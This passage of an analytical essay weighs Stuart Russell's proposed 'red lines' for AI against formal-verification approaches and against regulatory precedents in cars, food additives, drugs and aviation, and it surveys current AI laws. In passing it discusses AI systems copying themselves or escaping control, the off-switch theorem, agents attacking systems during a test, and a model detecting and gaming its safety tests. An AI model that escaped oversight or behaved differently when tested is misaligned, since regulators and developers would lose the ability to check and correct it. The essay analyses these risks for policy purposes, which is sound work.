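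Language models could pass some of these checks. The software that runs one is short compared with the model. It loads the parameters, does the arithmetic and outputs the next word. Engineers could plausibly prove that this software never opens a network connection, whatever the parameters are. Such a proof would also cover models that anyone can download, which barriers on a company's own servers can't. But the model would have to work offline, and the chip couldn't check whether the model's output explained how to make nerve gas.

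### Black boxes that write proofs

Largely because of language models, formal verification and AI research overlap much more now than in 2023, when Russell complained that they hardly did. The proof for the operating system core seL4 took roughly 20 person-years, and work on that scale is the main reason so little software comes with a proof. In 2024 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AutoVerus, a tool built on a language model, had completed more than 90 percent of 150 proofs about small programs. In 2025 the start-up Harmonic reported machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems in that year's Mathematical Olympiad.

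A regulator that trusts the checker doesn't need to understand the language model that wrote the proof, as with the verifier in guaranteed safe AI. A company could therefore keep a language model in its laboratory and sell only the verified programs it writes. Under Russell's original rule, which applies to released systems, the language model would never need approval. But the model might still attack something while it worked, as the agents in the Hugging Face test did.

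Russell's alternatives may arrive sooner because language models can do the tedious work of building them, so a law that stopped companies from developing language models could delay those alternatives. But the buyer would receive only the verified program, which doesn't replace a general-purpose assistant.

The checker also can't check whether the specification is any good. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A person would probably notice this mistake, but might not notice a similar one in a specification of 1,000 lines, especially if a language model had written the specification too.

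### Which red lines each approach could respect

A developer could prove compliance with some red lines much more easily than with others:

| Approach | Copying and break-ins | Weapons advice | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic program | Provable if the program has no access to files or networks | Provable only if the program's data excludes the relevant science | Not provable, since a wrong assumption can lead to a false accusation |
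| Formal oracle | Provable, since the AI can only pick inference steps | Provable only if the premises exclude the relevant science | Provable only if the premises about real people are true |
| Assistance game | Depends on what the user wants | Depends on what the user wants | Depends on what the user wants |
| Verified program written by a language model | Provable if the specification rules them out | Provable for programs with a short list of possible outputs | Provable for programs with a short list of possible outputs |

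Russell's program for finding fake accounts could defame someone. If a family shares a computer and its members often recommend one another, the program might conclude that one dishonest person owns all their accounts. An official could find the assumption that caused the error, which would be very difficult with a language model, but the false accusation would be just as harmful.

Assistance games do worst here because the assistant is designed to give people what they want. If the game includes only one user and she wants to break into a hospital's computers, a perfect assistant would help her. The designers would have to include everyone else's interests in the score or add the red lines separately.

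But of these approaches, only assistance games address why a system might try to copy itself. The others take away the means to do so, whereas the off-switch theorem describes conditions under which a machine has no reason to escape. That is closer to Russell's rule against attempts, although the theorem covers only one decision about one action, and nobody has shown that a large trained system meets its conditions.

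No published work seems to have tested any of these approaches against one of Russell's red lines. Noninterference proofs come closest, since they establish that a program won't disclose certain private information, but researchers usually prove this for ordinary software. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much their Minecraft assistant helped, not whether it would do anything forbidden. The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it would satisfy a rule against copying itself because, like a chess program, it had no way to do so.

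## How regulators have treated products that could not meet a standard

No developer sells a well-founded system that could replace a general-purpose assistant, so a law requiring compliance with red lines would probably take effect before any assistant could meet it. Governments have passed such laws before. A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that existing products can't meet, set so that industry will develop products that can. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that someone has already shown, at least in an experiment or pilot project, that a technology can meet the standard.

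Critics expect Russell's rule to end the technology, and Russell expects industry to change it. Governments have also sometimes relaxed the standard.

### Cars that nobody could build

In 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by the same percentage a year later. The bill's chief Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie, said industry would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca of Ford said the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*.

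The engineer Eugène Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. A converter passes exhaust over a bed of platinum and similar metals, where carbon monoxide and leftover fuel turn into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers didn't install converters, and the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such devices off the market.

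The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 car emission limits for one year if carmakers showed that the technology to meet them wasn't available and a National Academy of Sciences study didn't find otherwise. Volvo applied in March 1972, American companies followed, and the EPA refused. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to order a suspension but told the EPA to reconsider. The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one, because a large carmaker might have to stop production. Once the companies had presented evidence that they couldn't comply, the EPA had to justify its prediction that they could.

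Congress had put the burden of proof on the companies, as Russell wants to do with AI developers. The court moved part of it back because a shutdown would be so costly. A judge could reason the same way about language models that millions of people use at work.

The EPA granted the extra year in April 1973 and set looser interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Even these limits were strict enough that manufacturers adopted catalytic converters. General Motors had said in 1973 that fitting converters to its 1975 cars was out of the question, according to a 1975 commentary in the Congressional Record. It then fitted them to 85 percent of its cars and found that they saved fuel, because engineers no longer had to detune the engines to reduce emissions. Across the industry, the share of new cars with an oxidizing catalyst rose from zero in the 1974 model year to 81 percent in 1975,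 according to the National Research Council.

In *Statement by the President*, Gerald Ford (1975) recalled asking Congress to modify the emission limits so that cars could use less fuel. In 1977 Congress further postponed the limits on carbon monoxide and unburned fuel, to the 1980 and 1981 models, and allowed two and a half times as much nitrogen oxide as the original law. Most 1981 cars had a three-way converter, which removes all three pollutants. The U.S. Department of Transportation called it the only device on production cars that could meet the original limits.

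The rule therefore changed the technology without ending it, about six years late and with one limit relaxed. Most carmakers added a catalytic converter to the exhaust rather than redesigning the engine, and the Department of Transportation noted that companies outside the car industry had developed the core of the converter. Honda redesigned combustion and met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Russell hopes that AI developers will respond as Honda did, but a red line based only on what a system does would let them choose an add-on too.

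Carmakers also have to show fairly little before a sale. For each group of similar cars, they test a prototype, which may have an artificially aged converter, and submit the data to show that the cars will stay within the limits for their useful life. Useful life was defined as 120,000 miles when the National Research Council reported. Carmakers do not have to explain every reaction in the cylinder. Officials later test cars already in use and can order a recall.

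These later checks matter because a product can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. American researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A regulator who suspected that a language model detected its tests would need an equivalent of the road measurement.

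Courts have allowed regulators to set limits ahead of technology if they have a reasoned forecast that it will catch up. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, judges upheld a 1985 limit on diesel soot that no available technology could meet, citing recent progress and the industry's own predictions. A red-line law would be harder to defend this way, because Russell now doubts that anyone can ever give the required guarantees for a giant black box. The forecast would have to be about some other kind of AI, and no pilot version of a general-purpose assistant of that kind exists.

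In the same years, regulators had much less success getting the same carmakers to install automatic restraints. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring airbags or other restraints that worked without any action by the passenger. In 1972 a federal appeals court agreed that the department could require technology that companies had yet to perfect, but found that the department hadn't specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough for carmakers to know whether their cars had passed. Successive administrations then postponed, canceled and revived the rule. Airbags did not become compulsory in every new car until the 1998 model year.

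### Additives that must never cause cancer

The Delaney Clause of 1958 is closer in form to a behavioral red line because it set no acceptable rate of harm. It barred any food additive that studies showed to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose or benefit.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this kind of rule to two artificial sweeteners, with opposite results. In 1969 the government withdrew cyclamate after tests linked it to tumors in rats, and makers of diet drinks switched to saccharin. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw saccharin too. No other low-calorie sweetener was then on the American market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Within months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress kept extending the moratorium until 2000, by which time scientists had concluded that the tumors in rats didn't imply a danger to people.

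The clause also became stricter without any change in its wording, because chemists learned to detect smaller traces. A rule that an AI system must never defame anyone would tighten in a similar way, because a model with a constant error rate would commit more violations as its number of users grew, and journalists would find more of them.

Pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food also counted as additives. In 1988 the EPA found that four pesticides already in use caused cancer, but it kept allowing them because it considered the risk negligible. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, the EPA generally defined negligible as no more than one extra case of cancer per million people over a lifetime. On 8 July 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Delaney Clause did not allow this exception (Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992)).

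The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in February 1993. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides caused cancer at some dose and might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had headed the EPA, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. Because the clause didn't cover raw food, a farmer might be allowed to spray tomatoes sold fresh but not tomatoes sold for canning.

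The EPA moved slowly. In 1994 the GAO reported that the agency had proposed to revoke the permissions for processed food at issue in the case but had not yet revoked the matching ones for raw food, although its own policy required it to. In August 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the clause. Regulators must now have a reasonable certainty that the residues will do no harm. The law professor Frank Cross called this new standard perhaps the Act's most striking provision in *The Consequences of Consensus*, although his subtitle criticized the Act's "dangerous compromises".

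The pesticide episode is the best precedent for the claim that a "never" rule would become unworkable. Congress changed the law because it was being enforced literally against tiny risks, and nobody had to show that compliance was impossible in general. The new standard was close to the "high-confidence guarantees" in the 2025 World Economic Forum article. A court could also require literal enforcement of a red-line statute that said "never" and mentioned no level of confidence.

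But the absolute rule still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used a parallel clause for food colorings to withdraw Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a process that the agency said does not occur in humans. Manufacturers had two years to switch to other dyes.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

Until 1962, US drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. After thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the country, was found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. They require "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo and compare the results.

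A drug company does not have to explain why its drug works to win FDA approval. The agency approved lithium for mania in 1970, and the label still describes its mechanism as unknown. FDA labeling rules require a statement to that effect when no one knows how a drug works. American regulators have certified treatments with unexplained mechanisms for more than 60 years, so a regulator can certify at least some black boxes.

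Drug approval is a limited precedent for red lines because it weighs average benefit against average harm, a trade-off that red lines do not allow. The FDA will approve a cancer drug that kills a few patients if it saves many more. Drug trials also miss rare harms. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, when a long trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

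Russell objects that users attack a language model, while patients don't attack a drug. Antibiotics are one exception in medicine, because bacteria evolve resistance to them, so a trial result from one decade may not hold in the next. Regulators approve antibiotics anyway, and doctors change prescriptions as resistance spreads. Doctors usually have years to respond, whereas a prompt that defeats a language model can reach every user in a day.

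The 1962 law also covered most drugs that companies had introduced since 1938, which makes it a useful precedent for language models already on sale. The FDA asked panels of outside scientists to review the drugs. By 1984 it had finished reviewing more than 3,000 products and judged over 1,000 of them ineffective. One was Panalba, a widely prescribed combination of antibiotics. Its maker, Upjohn, pointed to years of use by doctors, but in 1970 a federal court held that commercial success was not substantial evidence of effectiveness. Many products stayed on sale during the long review, so patients kept taking ineffective medicines for years, but the industry survived.

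### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have chosen to allow a technology they can't fully check in some jobs and keep it out of others. Engineers give each component an assurance level, from A, where an error could cause a catastrophe, down to levels at which errors matter little. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wrote in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, that it would at first accept no machine learning in components at levels A or B. It cited its limited experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet several of the hardest objectives, and promised to revisit the limit later.

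Below that limit, applicants must define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training and test data represent them. They must also keep the test data separate, calculate how much worse the network might perform on new data, and check that it remains stable and robust in adverse conditions. EASA (2026) told regulators from Asia and the Pacific that it can be difficult to specify a learned system's behavior fully in advance, as engineers do with conventional software, but that this difficulty can't lower safety expectations.

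This approach suits a network that reads runway signs from a camera, because engineers can describe the lighting, distance and weather. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown learned systems, including one for runway signs, to be compatible with conventional aviation assurance up to level C. No applicant could describe a chatbot's operating conditions this way, because they are whatever people type.

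In its guidance, EASA foresees pilots using language models to speak to cockpit systems. The interface must be transparent enough for the pilot to notice easily when it has misinterpreted her. EASA also says in its 2026 paper that a software tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A language model that writes code with machine-checked proofs might fit this exception, so aviation may already have a place for black-box models that are used in development but not installed on the aircraft.

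The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, takes a position closer to Russell's. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. EASA hasn't adopted that rule. It told Halldale that the regulation it proposed in November 2025 would initially limit how critical an AI system could be and prohibit learning during operation. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the industry was still waiting for the agency's responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

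While EASA writes general rules, it handles individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for designs that existing rules don't cover. It issued one for machine learning in April 2022. In October 2025 AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. In June 2026 EASA proposed an extended version of its guidance that covers advanced automation that may operate without a human present.

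### Why the outcomes differed

The converter and airbag rules fared differently in large part because tailpipe emissions were easier to measure than crash protection. Two inspectors who each put a probe in the same tailpipe will get nearly the same reading. The airbag rule was delayed for years, partly because it didn't define its test dummy precisely enough. Among the red lines, copying comes closest to tailpipe emissions in how easily it can be measured. A rule against defamation would have the same problem as the early airbag rule, because officials have no standard test for defamation.

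A substitute can be worse than the original as long as people will accept it. Diet drinks survived the loss of cyclamate because saccharin was available. If a law removed language models and left only narrow tools, users would probably protest as saccharin users did, and legislators would be tempted to respond in the same way. A red line that language models could satisfy with a barrier, such as the one on copying, would not require a substitute.

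The power to grant delays has mattered as much as the deadlines. The Clean Air Act gave the EPA limited power to suspend emission standards under published conditions, and Congress itself made the larger changes. The Delaney Clause gave the EPA no such power, so the agency created its own exception and lost in court. Delays let carmakers keep selling dirtier cars, but each came with interim limits that still required improvement. A red-line law could do the same by requiring strong barriers now and evidence about the model itself later.

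Carmakers had more than three and a half years to meet the law's first deadline and could sell existing models in the meantime. Russell's 2023 proposal to take a system off the market as soon as it crosses a red line is much harsher. A deadline several years away would be closer to the precedents that worked, but it would leave today's models in use during years that Russell considers dangerous.

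### What current AI rules require before release

The AI rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly require developers to describe and manage risks. A developer of a language model can comply with each of the following:

| Rule | Status | What the developer does before release | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published July 2025; a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Assesses severe risks and sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model | The developer, by criteria it sets in advance |
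| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publishes a safety framework and, by the time of release, a summary of its risk assessments | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | The developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Sets up internal controls, with no stated test for a particular model | The developer, with an auditor it hires and a committee of its board |

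None of them demands proof that a behavior will not occur.

The EU code comes closest. Its signatories commit to examining four kinds of risk, including offensive hacking and loss of human control, and to releasing a model only if they find the risks acceptable. This resembles a safety case under the graded standard. The AI Act also lets the European Commission seek a model's restriction or recall, so an official outside the company can intervene. But the developer writes the criteria and is not required to set them close to Russell's figures.

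Much of the remaining detail in the code is about organization. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment that requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It finds that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. A company could fill all four roles well and still be unable to show that its model will never attempt a break-in.

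California's law, passed after the veto of SB 1047, covers some of the behaviors that worry Russell. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A developer that honestly published a weak assessment would meet the publication requirement.

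New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have let the state challenge the decision to release, though it fell well short of requiring proof. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

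Unlike the other regulators discussed here, EASA tells applicants in advance which functions are closed to machine learning for now, a difference that has little to do with proof. The AI laws in California and New York don't bar any model from any function, so a developer that files the required documents may connect the same language model to a homework tutor or a power station.
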